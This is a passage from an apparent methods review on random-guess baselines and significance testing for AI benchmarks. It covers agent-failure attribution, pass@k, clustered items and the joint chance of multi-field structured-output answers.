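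The choice of rule matters, however. On held-out runs from the algorithm-built logs, a guesser that always names the second step is right 26.0% of the time, ten percentage points more than one that always names the first. This is slightly above the best step accuracy in the original Who&When study, about 25.5%. The three specialist systems still do much better than this guesser.

A guesser that names the second step and copies the agent's name from the log gets the whole two-part answer right as often as it gets the step right. Its success rate is more than double that of a uniform guess at the step, which Naagarajan and Streif estimate is right 12.0% of the time, close to the lower of the two estimates in the previous section.

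Recent papers on new methods tend to use weaker baselines than this. *StepFinder* (2026) uses a uniform random guess at the step as its lower bound. *ReCast* (2026) adds a baseline that always names the first step. Neither baseline would show the advantage of naming the second step.

A system that scores below a strong content-blind rule may still be using the content. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with a rule that always places the error at the final step, using 168 runs of an agent that answers questions about videos. The rule was right on 123 runs and GPT-4.1 on 111. GPT-4.1 found 27 of the 45 errors in earlier steps, which the rule always misses, but scored lower overall because it missed 39 errors at the final step.

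### Other cues that need no reading

The last-step rule also works on some benchmarks whose labels don't depend on a give-up convention. Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, inserts an error at a known step of a run. Xu and Gao applied a rule that always names either the final or the next-to-last step. They chose between the two steps separately for each of eight agent systems, on held-out tasks. The rule was right on 51.4% of 6,257 text runs, but its accuracy varied widely by system. It was right on 78.8% of runs from MathChat, 0.6% from ALFAgent, which plays text games, and none from DyLAN.

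Despite the 0.6% result, ALFAgent's runs contain a different cue to where the error is. In 310 of the 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning continues up to the step with the error and then stops, a side effect of how the benchmark inserts errors. A rule that names the last step with any reasoning is therefore right 99.7% of the time without using the content, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1, which reads the whole run.

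Models can learn this cue. Xu and Gao trained two smaller language models on some of the ALFAgent labels, and these models scored between 99.7% and 100% on runs from other tasks. Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error, without moving the error. The trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while GPT-4.1's fell by about 4.

The cue also raises the baseline for a multi-part answer. Who&When Pro's prompt requires the agent, the step and one of 17 error types, and GPT-4.1 got all three right on 25.1% of the ALFAgent runs. The agent is easy to name here, since GPT-4.1 never got it wrong. With 30 steps and 17 types, a uniform guesser would get both the step and the type right about 0.2% of the time. But only six types occur in these runs, and the published counts imply that the most common accounts for at least 54 of the 311. A guesser that always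 named the last step with reasoning and the most common type would get at least 17% of the complete answers right. This reduces GPT-4.1's lead over guessing from about 25 points to at most eight.

Partial credit can help a constant guesser more. Aegis, another benchmark that Xu and Gao audited, asks which agents in a conversation were at fault, which can be any number of them. Blaming every agent gives an F1 score of 49.2%, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. The F1 score is calculated over the agents from all 600 conversations together, so blaming every agent identifies most of those at fault, and the false accusations only partly offset this. If an answer counts only when the whole set is right, blaming every agent scores 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scores 20.7%.

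### Detecting that a run failed

Rules that ignore the content can also help predict whether a run failed, because failed runs may be longer or shorter than successful ones. Naagarajan and Streif tested this on 660 airline and retail runs, of which 596 failed. The figures below are AUCs, so 0.5 is chance.

| Signal | All runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
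| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Mistral-Small-24B as judge | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |
| Internal activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |

The detector that reads internal activations does best. In each run, it finds the step whose activations lie furthest from those of successful runs and uses that distance as the suspicion score. Naagarajan and Streif emphasize its statistically significant advantage of 0.147 over transcript length. But the number of steps is a stronger content-blind signal than length, and the detector beats it by only 0.071. On airline runs, the detector scores 0.783 and the step count 0.769. The case for reading the activations therefore depends mainly on the retail runs, where counting steps works poorly.

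The language-model judge did no better than chance. It labeled 99% of the runs as failed, so Naagarajan and Streif ranked the runs by the probability it assigned to failure, which gave a score of 0.433. The judge would have looked good on accuracy, because always answering "failed" is correct for 90% of these runs. A likely reason for the poor ranking is that successful runs can end with the same polite transfer as failed ones, and the judge was given the transcript but not the database.

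Even a good ranking gives many false alarms when failures are rare. One version of the detector combines the activations with tool errors and a measure of the text. With a threshold that flags 10% of successful runs, it catches 63.2% of failures. On a test set where 87% of runs failed, 98% of its alerts were correct, compared with 87% if it had flagged every run. If 50 runs in 1,000 fail, it catches about 32 of them and raises 95 false alarms, so 25% of its alerts are correct. At a failure rate of 1%, only 6% of its alerts are correct. These rates are still five or six times what random alerts would achieve, so the detector could help people decide which runs to check first.

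### Fields that are usually empty

A constant guesser does especially well on a field that is rarely filled in, because "empty" is nearly always the right answer. *Bundesrecht* (Darji, Heckelmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that splits German legal citations into fields. The citation "§ 81 Abs. 1 Nr. 1 Buchst. a BGB" points to section 81 of the civil code, then to a subsection (*Absatz*), a number (*Nummer*) and a letter (*Buchstabe*). Other citations name a sentence (*Satz*).

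The test covered 2,944 citations. The strict score counts a field as correct if the program's output matches the human annotation, including when both are empty. The F1 score ignores cases where both are empty. The column for always leaving the field empty is calculated from the number of filled values. Its scores are minimums because one citation can contain several values.

| Field | Filled values | Always empty, strict (%) | Program, strict (%) | Program, F1 (%) |
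|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsection | 2,141 | at least 27.3 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| Sentence | 861 | at least 70.8 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Number | 465 | at least 84.2 | 99.2 | 96.6 |
| Letter | 29 | at least 99.0 | 99.7 | 80.0 |

The letter field has the highest strict score and the lowest F1. The whole data set contains only 29 letters, so a program that never reported one would be right on at least 2,915 citations. The actual program is right on 2,934. Its precision and recall imply that it found 22 of the 29 letters and reported 4 that weren't there. Darji and colleagues point out this effect and recommend F1 for this field.

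The monitoring task has the same problem. A log without a fault has no fault type and no step, so a program that always answers "no fault" gets both fields right on every clean log. Joint scoring doesn't remove this advantage when the fields are empty together. It would remove the advantage in the German data, where every citation names at least a section or an article, so a program that left everything blank would get no complete citation right.

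### Preferred answer letters

Guessers can also prefer an answer because of its label. *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of this in language models. It used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question, and found that models were more likely to produce some answer letters than others, which affected their scores. The study compared this tendency to a student's habit of always picking A when unsure.

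To measure the preference, Moore and colleagues removed the question and replaced all four options with the same word. They averaged each letter's probability over the 24 possible orders of the letters, so that a letter's position in the list wouldn't affect the result.

Favoring A raises a model's score on questions whose answer is A and lowers it on the rest. If each of the four letters is correct equally often, a model that always guesses A still averages 25%. It does better only if A is correct more than 25% of the time, and an evaluator can prevent that by balancing the key or shuffling the options.

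### Choosing a guesser

The uniform guesser is the right comparison for measuring how well a system could score by knowing only the answer format. Its score stays the same if a new version of the test has a different mix of answers. It is also enough when the designers have balanced the answer key across complete answers, not just within each field.

A constant answer or a positional rule is a better baseline than uniform chance for testing a claim that a system read and understood the item. A monitor for agent failures that is no more accurate than always guessing the last step may still have some skill, but its raw accuracy isn't evidence of that skill. Evaluators should use the best rule they can find, and they should choose it on different items from the ones they score.

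The sampling guesser is mainly useful as a baseline for a system whose answers occur with about the same frequencies as those in the key. Shuffling such a system's answers among the items would give a score of about Σp², so a higher score means its answers depend on the item. But Σp² is too low a standard for judging whether a system is useful, because always giving the most common answer would usually score higher.

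A serious objection to the stronger baselines is that the guesser uses information from the answer key. In the example with two agents, the constant guesser gets 40% only because someone who knew which pair is common chose its answer. A language model given the test for the first time has no such information, so it might need real skill to reach 40%. Choosing the rule on held-out items removes the luck, but the guesser keeps its advantage because those items come from the same test.

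In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) train a text-only model on part of a visual test's questions and answers, then score it on the rest without showing it any images or video. One such test, VSI-Bench, measures spatial understanding in video, and the answer to more than half of its counting questions is "2". The training raised the model's score on VSI-Bench from 24.7% to 42.7%. They describe this result as a stress test of the benchmark, not as the performance of a model, since a system under evaluation never sees those answers.

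But a system can learn the same patterns from other data. Brown and colleagues trained another model on 10,000 new questions made from the same templates as VSI-Bench but with different scenes. Its score without the video rose from 25.9% to 44.7%, although it had never seen the test's answers. The models that learned where ALFAgent's reasoning stops are a similar case. A rule fitted to labels is therefore a fair comparison for a system trained on data like the test. For a system without such training, it is better to treat the rule's score as a warning about the test and report the uniform baseline beside it.

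The objection is weaker against a rule that someone could have chosen before seeing the labels. Always naming the last step is such a rule, because the last step is an obvious guess for a run that ended in failure. Always naming the second step looks like a good idea only to someone who has seen the Who&When labels. Naagarajan and Streif report that their conclusions would have been the same if they had used the last-step rule on every data set instead of choosing the best rule for each.

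## How far above chance must a score be to count as evidence?

A score above the baseline may still be luck. The usual check is to calculate how often a guesser would do at least as well. If every item has the same joint chance c and the guesses are independent, the number of correct answers out of n follows a binomial distribution. The probability of getting at least x right is then

P(X ≥ x) = Σ C(n, j) c^j (1 − c)^(n − j), summed from j = x to j = n

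This probability is a p-value. A binomial test compares it with a threshold chosen in advance, conventionally 5%. In the monitoring task, joint chance is 0.5%, so a uniform guesser would get an average of 0.5 reports correct on 100 logs.

| Fully correct reports out of 100 | Probability that a guesser does at least as well |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39% |
| 2 | 9.0% |
| 3 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 0.17% |
| 10 | about 1 in 9 billion |

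Two correct reports out of 100 could easily be luck, but three are hard to explain that way, so a monitor that fails 97 times in 100 can be clearly above chance. This shows only that its reports contain some information about the logs, not that the monitor is competent. A score of 55 out of 100 on yes/no questions is weaker evidence of above-chance performance, because a guesser scores at least that high 18% of the time.

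Three correct reports also leave the monitor's real accuracy very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6% to 8.5%. Failing the test is only weak evidence that a monitor is guessing, because one that gets 3% of reports right in the long run, six times the chance rate, would get fewer than three right on 42% of 100-log tests.

A score's p-value depends on how the guesser is assumed to choose its answers. In the malware part of CyberSOCEval, each question has nine options, and any number of them may be correct. Deason and colleagues estimate chance at 0.63% for a guesser that first picks at random how many options to tick, and at 4.3% for one that always ticks a single option. Three correct answers out of 100 would have a p-value of about 2.5% against the first guesser and 81% against the second.

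### When chance differs between items

If items have different joint chances, the expected number of correct guesses is the sum of those chances. The number of correct guesses follows a Poisson binomial distribution, which Yauney and Mimno use for logic puzzles with two to five options. *How to measure the optimality of word or gesture order* (2026) uses the same distribution to test whether languages order words efficiently.

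In the earlier test, half the logs have 5 steps and half have 35. With 50 of each, the expected number of correct guesses is 50 × 1/50 + 50 × 1/350, or 1.14. A guesser gets three or more right 10.7% of the time and four or more right 2.8% of the time, so the monitor now needs four. Someone who used the average length of 20 steps would calculate a 1.4% chance of three or more correct guesses and wrongly call three correct reports significant. A binomial test using the mean joint chance, 1.14%, gives almost exactly the right answer here. It is usually conservative, because differences between items make the guesser's total slightly less variable than the test assumes.

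Simulation works when there is no convenient formula, for example with partial credit or forbidden combinations. The evaluator runs the guesser through the whole test perhaps 10,000 times, using the real grader, and counts how often it reaches the system's score. A permutation test keeps the system's answers and shuffles the answer key among the items to check whether the system's answers depend on the items.

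*Target Selection with a Disappearing-Stimulus Mixed-Reality P300 Interface* (2026) combines several of these checks. The interface uses brain signals to infer which of 25 cells a person is attending to, and it must get both the row and the column right. Uniform joint chance is 1/25, but some cells were targets more often than others, so the study also tests against 10.9%, the product of the shares of the most common row and column (9/24 × 7/24). With 24 trials, four correct selections would pass the test against 1/25, but it would take six to pass the test against 10.9%. The study also uses a permutation test that shuffles the targets within each participant's trials, which preserves the uneven mix of targets without assuming that rows and columns are independent.

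A fixed rule, such as always naming the last step, should be compared with the system item by item because both answer the same items. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) does this by reporting paired differences from the best constant answer. Only items where one is right and the other wrong show which is more accurate. In the previous section's audit of video-question runs, GPT-4.1 was right on 27 of these items and the last-step rule on 39. A set of 66 fair coin flips would split at least this unevenly about 18% of the time, so the rule's lead may be due to chance.

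### Which field carries the result?

One well-answered field can produce a joint score far above chance. A monitor that always named the right step but guessed the other two fields would get 1/2 × 1/5, or 10%, of its reports fully right, the same score as the monitor in the opening example. A monitor that got all three fields right on about 9.5% of the logs and guessed every field on the rest would also score 10%.

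| Monitor | Fault flag (%) | Type (%) | Step (%) | All three (%) | Type, when the step is right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses everything | 50 | 20 | 5 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Knows the step, guesses the rest | 50 | 20 | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| Understands 9.5% of logs | 54.8 | 27.6 | 14.1 | 10 | 74 |

The evaluator can identify the second monitor from the per-field scores alone, since two of its fields are at chance. The third monitor is only slightly above chance on each field. Its ability shows in the last column, because when it gets the step right, it usually gets the type right too. This conditional accuracy has its own baseline, 20% here, and its own sample size, the number of logs on which the step was right. With only three such logs, the evaluator can't learn much from it.

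A few items can account for a result in the same way. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (Trichelair, Emami and colleagues, 2019) re-examined the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 sentences in which a system must decide which of two things a pronoun refers to. In 37 of them, a system can find the answer by word association. For instance, in "I'm sure that my map will show this building; it is very famous", the word "famous" is more closely associated with "building" than with "map".

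The smallest version of GPT-2, using one method of scoring sentences, got 152 sentences right, or 55.7% of the test. Random guessing would score at least that high about 3.5% of the time. But the model got 73% of the 37 easy sentences right and 53% of the others. Random guessing would do at least as well on those others about 20% of the time. The overall result is therefore good evidence that the model picks up word associations, but weak evidence of the common-sense reasoning the test was designed to measure.

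### The best of many runs

A lucky score is more likely when an evaluator reports the best of several runs. Trichelair and colleagues calculate that one run of random guessing scores above 55% on the Winograd test 4% to 5% of the time, but the best of ten runs does so 37% of the time.

Yauney and Mimno's maximum random baseline, the expected score of the best of t independent guessers, comes from the same binomial distribution. Let F(x) be the binomial probability that one guesser gets at most x items right. All t guessers get at most x right with probability F(x)^t, so the best of them gets exactly x with probability F(x)^t − F(x − 1)^t. Averaging over the possible values of x gives

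maximum random baseline = (1/n) × Σ x × [F(x)^t − F(x − 1)^t], summed from x = 0 to x = n

For 20 runs of the monitoring test, this is 2.1%, about four times the joint chance of 0.5%.

The best of t random guessers often beats this average, so beating it is not a significance test. The p-value for a best score of x is 1 − F(x − 1)^t. The best of 20 random runs averages 2.1 correct reports but gets at least three about 25% of the time. The p-value for four correct reports is 3.3%, so a monitor chosen as the best of 20 needs four correct reports, while a single run needs three.

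Yauney and Mimno applied the maximum random baseline to six language models with about 7 billion parameters each, compressed to make the test harder, on 16 tasks from BIG-bench Lite. They put one, two or four worked examples in the prompt and kept the best score from up to 200 choices of examples. Of the 288 best scores, 255 beat the ordinary random baseline, but 56 of those (22%) were below the maximum random baseline, and more would presumably have failed a 5% test.

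The reversals were concentrated in the harder tasks. Three of the 16 tasks accounted for 35 of the 56 reversals, and eight had none. The share was lower, at 3.3%, 6.0% and 9.8%, in three sets of results published by other researchers, which had larger tests, better models or fewer prompts. The 22% is a 2024 figure for small models, so it is not an estimate for current systems. But any test on which systems score close to chance has the same problem.

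Later work on repeated guessing cites the baseline, but examples of evaluators using it are hard to find. One obstacle is that papers often omit the number of runs. In a random sample of 20 papers from 2023 on prompting with examples, Yauney and Mimno found three that disclosed reporting the best of several prompts, and only one of those reported how many times it had used the test data.

The calculation also treats the runs as independent. Different prompts to the same model tend to produce similar answers, so 20 prompts are less likely to produce a lucky score than 20 independent guessers, and the baseline is somewhat stricter than necessary. Researchers can avoid this issue by choosing the prompt on one set of items and scoring it once on another, where the ordinary baseline applies.

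Luck is also likely to inflate the winning score on a leaderboard. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) corrects winning scores by repeatedly resampling the benchmark. In its simulations, the correction reduces this inflation, but models with nearly equal ability remain hard to rank.

Testing more hypotheses also makes it more likely that at least one will pass by luck. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tests three models in four subjects, so it divides a 1% threshold by 12. If an evaluator tests a monitor's joint accuracy and each of its three fields, that makes four tests. The usual 5% threshold becomes 1.25%, and three correct reports out of 100 no longer pass.

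### Repeated attempts

Some evaluations give a system k attempts at each item and count the item as solved if any attempt is right. Researchers call this score pass@k, or coverage. Lucky answers accumulate much faster here than when choosing the best run, because the system keeps its hits from every attempt. A guesser with chance c on each independent attempt solves an item with probability

1 − (1 − c)^k

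If it never repeats an answer, and only one answer is correct, the probability is simply k × c until it runs out of answers. These are the baselines for the monitor's 200 possible reports:

| Attempts per log | Independent guesses (%) | Guesses without repeats (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 100 | 39.4 | 50 |
| 200 | 63.3 | 100 |

A monitor that gets 20 independent attempts at each log must solve at least 16 of 100 logs to score significantly above chance in a binomial test at the 5% level.

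On open-answer questions, a guesser can try common answers. *Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2025) builds such a guesser for MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. It ignores the problem and submits the k most frequent answers in the training data. On 128 test problems with 1,000 attempts each, the guesser solved 73%. Llama-3-70B solved 97%, which gives it a chance-adjusted score of 89% if the guesser's score counts as chance.

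Among weaker models, every Pythia model that Yona and colleagues examined, up to 12 billion parameters, gained less from repeated attempts than the list did. An earlier experiment had found that Pythia-160M, a very small model, solved 0.27% of MATH problems in one attempt and 57% within 10,000 attempts, which could suggest hidden ability. But when Yona and colleagues read ten solutions in which the largest Pythia model had reached the right answer, they found that the reasoning was wrong in nine.

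Yona and colleagues then tried a mixture of ten answers from the model and 990 from the list. For Llama-3-70B this solved 91% of the problems, and they conclude that most of the benefit of repeated sampling comes from the first few samples. That is true of the total, but the remaining samples still matter for the hard problems, since taking all 1,000 from the model cut the share left unsolved from 9% to 3%. On questions about facts, the list eventually beat the models' own samples.

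The list has two advantages over a model. It uses the frequency of each answer in the training data, and it never repeats an answer, whereas a model may give the same wrong answer hundreds of times. Yona and colleagues acknowledge the second advantage and note that diversifying a model's answers might let it beat the list by more. A model that loses to the list therefore isn't necessarily guessing, but its coverage alone is no evidence of reasoning.

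Researchers later raised the same concern in a debate about training. Models trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems usually beat their starting models on one attempt, but the starting models often catch up when both get hundreds or thousands of attempts. Some researchers have taken this to mean that the starting models could already solve more problems than their single-attempt scores suggest. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) reply in *Beyond Pass@k* that allowing many attempts rewards luck. On one set of probability problems, whose answers take only 30 values, the starting model solved every problem within 8,192 attempts. A guesser that knew the 30 values and picked among them at random would solve about 97% of the problems within 100 attempts.

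*MATH-Beyond* (2025) reports that many starting models solve nearly all of AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, when given 1,024 attempts per problem. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that submitted each number once would solve the whole set in 1,000 attempts per problem. With 1,024 independent random guesses per problem, it would solve 64% of the set on average. The models may well be reasoning on many of these problems, but their pass@1024 scores can't establish that they are.

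One response is to limit k. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) caps it at 32 attempts to keep repeated guessing from dominating the score. That cap may be too high, depending on c, since at least one of 32 random guesses among 30 possible answers would be correct 66% of the time.

Dragoi and colleagues instead propose Cover@τ, which counts a problem as solved only if at least a share τ of the attempts are right. Averaged over five kinds of mathematics problem, the starting model got 14.9% of problems right on at least a fifth of its attempts, and 1.1% on at least four fifths. The best trained model got 33.6% and 23.3%. To exclude guessing, the threshold must be well above c, the chance of guessing right, because a coin-flipper on yes/no questions easily passes a threshold of one fifth. Requiring consistency can nearly rule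 out success by guessing. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that a random guesser has about a 1 in 10 million chance of getting a five-option question right ten times out of ten.

The formula 1 − (1 − c)^k works for a guesser with a known chance, but it isn't reliable for predicting a real system's coverage from its average accuracy. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that it gives only an upper bound when attempts at the same problem are correlated. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a language model tried to answer about 12,000 legal questions from the options alone, eight times each with the options in different orders. It was right 38.3% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 38.3% chance of being right, the model would have answered 97.9% of the questions correctly at least once.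 It did so for only 70.7%, because it always missed some questions and always got others right. It answered 1,419 questions correctly all eight times, while uniform guessing among four options would do so for 0.2 questions on average.

### Items that belong together

The binomial test assumes that each item gets an independent guess. This assumption can fail when items share a document, a scene or a template. Suppose the 100 logs consist of 20 groups of five near-identical logs, and all five logs in a group have the same single correct report. A guesser that picks one report per group and repeats it gets all five logs right whenever that report is correct. It has a 9.5% chance of getting at least five logs right, compared with 0.016% for a guesser that makes a new guess for each log. Five correct reports would therefore be strong evidence against independent guessing but only weak evidence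 against repeated guessing.

Confidence intervals have the same problem, even if the system isn't guessing, because a system that understands one log in a group will probably understand the others. For equal groups of m items, the variance of the average score grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between the results for two items in the same group. With five logs per group and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3. The 100 logs then provide about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the interval should be about 1.7 times as wide.

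A common way to allow for this is to bootstrap whole groups. The evaluator draws groups at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original test, recalculates the score, and repeats this many times. The spread of these scores gives the interval. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) uses this method to test how well detectors can tell two AI systems apart from their answers to the same questions, resampling the questions and keeping both systems' answers to each question together. However, the method fails when successes are very rare. If no report is fully correct, every resample also scores zero and the interval has no width, so an exact binomial calculation that treats each group as one item is safer.

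Data can be grouped at several levels. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) covers 7 datasets, 5 models, 3 kinds of prompt and 15 random seeds, or 1,575 combinations. Its bootstrap resamples datasets first, then models, prompts and seeds. For a claim about new datasets, the relevant sample size is much closer to 7 than to 1,575.

With so few groups, even a perfectly consistent result is at most moderately significant. The brain-interface study compares two kinds of visual cue, treating each of its six participants as one unit. If the cues were equally good, each participant's difference would be equally likely to favor either cue, so there would be 2^6 = 64 equally likely patterns of signs. If all six participants do better with the same cue, the two-sided p-value is 2/64, or 3.1%, which is the smallest possible. The study therefore doesn't treat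 a non-significant difference as evidence that the two cues work equally well.

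## Do capability benchmarks report joint chance?

Some benchmarks report joint chance. AusClinBench calculates it for every question, TRIAD averages it over its groups, and Winoground gives the correct 16.67% for its group score. But three benchmarks from 2026 report how often models get a whole multi-part answer right and give no random-guess baseline, either for single fields or for the complete answer.

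*SO-Bench* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can turn images into structured data. A model receives an image, such as a menu, a chart or an app screen, along with an instruction and a schema, which lists the fields to fill in and the type of value each takes. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar task with written sources, including Wikipedia passages, text extracted from scanned documents, and meeting transcripts. *PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 questions about equipment in a simulated power grid. To answer them, agents have to search 24,939 documents and two years of hourly sensor readings.

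A fourth benchmark, *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), is closer to the monitoring task. Models must find the errors in logs of agents at work. Each log consists of spans, which are recorded operations such as a tool call. For each error, the model names the span and picks one of 20 categories.

| Benchmark | Fields | When a whole answer counts | Per-field baseline | Joint baseline | Joint chance |
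|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SO-Bench | From one to over 2,000 per schema; text, numbers and lists | Every field in the answer key matches | None | None | Near 0 if any field is hard to guess |
| Structured Output Benchmark | Usually 4 or 5 main fields, many of them nested | The output is identical to the key | None | None | Near 0 if any field is hard to guess |
| PowerBench, contextual questions | 6, of which 2 are short closed lists | Every field matches | None | None | Near 0, or about 17% for a partly informed guesser |
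| PowerBench, other questions | 6 or more, mostly precise numbers | Every field matches | None | None | Near 0 |
| TRAIL | Span and category | Both match | Not in the main results table | Not in the main results table | About 2%, or 9% for a stronger guesser |

The last column follows from the answer formats and the published counts. These benchmarks illustrate different kinds of answer. They are not a random sample, so they can't show how often papers leave out a baseline.

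### How strict is joint scoring?

On SO-Bench, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, matches 58.59% of fields but only 5.09% of whole outputs. The best model in the comparison, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, matches 71.46% of fields and 11.38% of whole outputs.

Independent errors across fields could produce a gap of this size. If every output had six fields and GPT-5-mini got each one right independently 58.59% of the time, it would get all six right on 4% of outputs. With five fields, it would be 7%. But the real outputs vary a lot in length, and the field score pools all the fields in the test, so longer outputs count for more.

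Many outputs fail because of only a few fields. Feng and colleagues also report scores from a more lenient grader. For fields whose value isn't printed in the image, such as a point on a line graph, this grader accepts numbers within 5% and text that is at least 80% similar, and it skips some optional fields unrelated to the instruction. Under these rules, GPT-5-mini's field score rises by less than two percentage points, to 60.29%, but its whole-output score doubles to 10.07%.

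Feng and colleagues found that in the remaining errors, the model had often given the right meaning in different words. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro inferred a sensible unit for a chart that didn't state one, but its wording differed too much from the answer key, so the whole output failed.

Joint scoring lowers accuracy much less when errors occur together. PowerBench's temporal questions ask an agent to find the sensor reading that was furthest from normal during an inspection, then describe how it changed over the next 72 hours. The answer has six fields, and an agent that chooses the wrong reading will get nearly all of them wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 88.1% of these fields and 85.0% of the complete answers right. If its errors had been independent, it would have got about 47% of the complete answers right.

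### Why leave the baseline out?

The best defence for not reporting joint chance is that it is often so close to zero that reporting it would change nothing. Joint chance can't be higher than the chance of guessing the hardest field. Suppose a model reads a receipt and reports whether the customer has paid, which of five kinds of shop it was, and the total. If there are 10,000 plausible totals, joint chance is 1/2 × 1/5 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100,000. Adjusting GPT-5-mini's score of 5.09% for that would leave it at 5.09%.

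This argument also applies to very low scores. Microsoft's Phi-4-Vision gets 0.46% of SO-Bench outputs exactly right, or about eight of nearly 1,800. At a joint chance of 1 in 100,000, a guesser would average about 0.02 correct outputs, so luck does not plausibly explain eight.

If the same 5.09% came from a test with three closed fields of two, three and four options, joint chance would be 1/24, or 4.2%, and the chance-adjusted score would be about 1%. Either result could be called "all fields correct", so the reader needs to know what the fields are.

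Most real schemas mix both kinds of field, and a single text field with thousands of possible values makes joint chance negligible. Leaving out a uniform joint baseline therefore probably does little harm to the whole-output scores in SO-Bench and the Structured Output Benchmark. The omission is harder to justify for scores that give credit field by field, because a guesser can still earn credit on the easy fields.

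### Open fields that are easy to fill

A field can accept any text and still be easy to guess. SO-Bench has an unusual example of this in its instructions. Sometimes a schema requires a value that isn't in the image, so the prompt tells models what to write instead:

- the schema's own default value, if it has one
- otherwise the first option on the list, if the field is a closed list
- otherwise "#" for text, 0 for a number and "false" for a yes/no field, adjusted if the schema forbids that value.

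Feng and colleagues used the same rules to create the answer key, so a program that applied them to every required field without looking at the image would be right whenever the information was missing. This resembles the empty-field effect in the German legal citations, except that the constant answer here is a placeholder instead of a blank.

SO-Bench doesn't report how many fields contain placeholders, so this program's score is unknown. That score could matter when interpreting the weaker models' results. Phi-4-Vision matches 27.27% of fields, and some of those matches may come from following the default rules instead of reading the image. A whole output would pass this way only if the correct answer for every scored field were a default value, which is presumably rare.

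Lenient grading of numbers also helps a guesser. Suppose the correct value is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100. A guess has a 1% chance of matching it exactly. If the grader accepts answers within 5% of the true value, a guess of 96 passes for every true value from 92 to 100, so it has a 9% chance. A description of the baseline should therefore state the tolerance. PowerBench is much stricter, typically allowing an error of only 0.0001 in its averages and deviations.

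Some questions contain part of the answer. One item in the Structured Output Benchmark asks whether the film directors Hal Ashby and Ciro Ippolito had the same nationality. The model must fill in six values: both names, both nationalities, a yes or no, and a written reason. A system that never saw the source passages could copy the names from the question and guess yes or no at random. It would average 2.5 correct values out of 6, or 42%, although its chance of getting all six right would be close to zero.

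The best model on the benchmark's text items, Z.ai's GLM-4.7, got 83.0% of values and 52.6% of whole outputs right. A baseline from a system that sees only the question and the schema would show how much of the 83.0% depends on the passages, though such a baseline is less necessary for interpreting the 52.6%.

The benchmark's overall score has a much higher floor. Singh and colleagues average seven measures, four of which concern only the form of the output:

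- whether it is valid and follows the schema
- whether it contains all the expected fields
- how closely its structure matches the key
- whether each value has the right type.

A program that filled in the schema with nonsense of the right type could get full marks on all four and zero on the other three, for an overall score of 4/7 (57%). It would score lower on items with lists, because the schema doesn't usually specify a list's length.

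The 21 models in the overall ranking scored between 73.2% and 87.0%. If the floor were 57%, the chance-adjusted scores would run from about 37% to 70%. The order of the models would stay the same, but the gap between the best and the worst would grow from 14 points to 32. Singh and colleagues do emphasize that valid structure doesn't mean correct content, and they treat the share of correct values as their main measure.

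### Short closed fields

PowerBench's contextual questions show how joint chance can stop being negligible once a guesser knows a little. The agent reads a report about an equipment fault and decides whether the load at the time was high, low or normal. It then multiplies the threshold of an alarm rule by 0.8, 1.2 or 0.9 accordingly, and checks whether the alarm would go off with the new threshold. The published example has this answer:

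| Field | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Load category | Low |
| New threshold | 102.0 |
| Unit | °C |
| Alarm triggered | No |
| First time triggered | None |
| Hours triggered | 0 |

A guesser that knows nothing about the equipment can't produce 102.0, so its joint chance is practically zero. But an agent could find the alarm rule, copy the old threshold and the unit, and guess the rest. It would have a 1 in 3 chance of picking the right load category, which determines the new threshold. If it then answers that the alarm wasn't triggered, the last two fields follow as well.

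This guesser's joint chance is therefore one third of the share of questions on which the alarm stays silent. PowerBench doesn't report that share. If the share were half, the guesser would get about 17% of the answers fully right without reading the fault report or any sensor data. The product rule would give a figure close to zero.

These fields seem easier to guess than the others. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick retrieved only 14% of the evidence it needed for the contextual questions but got 36.5% of their fields right. On the other two kinds of question, where most fields are precise numbers or times, it retrieved less than 1% of the evidence and got 2.8% and 1.4% of fields right. An agent that always answered "not triggered" and picked the load category at random would get about 31% of the contextual fields right if half the alarms were not triggered. This doesn't prove that Llama was guessing,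 but it makes the 36.5% hard to interpret without a baseline.

This objection does not undermine the strongest results. GLM-5.3 got 96.7% of the contextual answers fully right, far above 17%. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max got 40.0%, which would fall to 28% after adjusting for a 17% chance of guessing correctly. PowerBench's headline score weights the three kinds of question equally, so a 17% floor on one of them would add less than six points.

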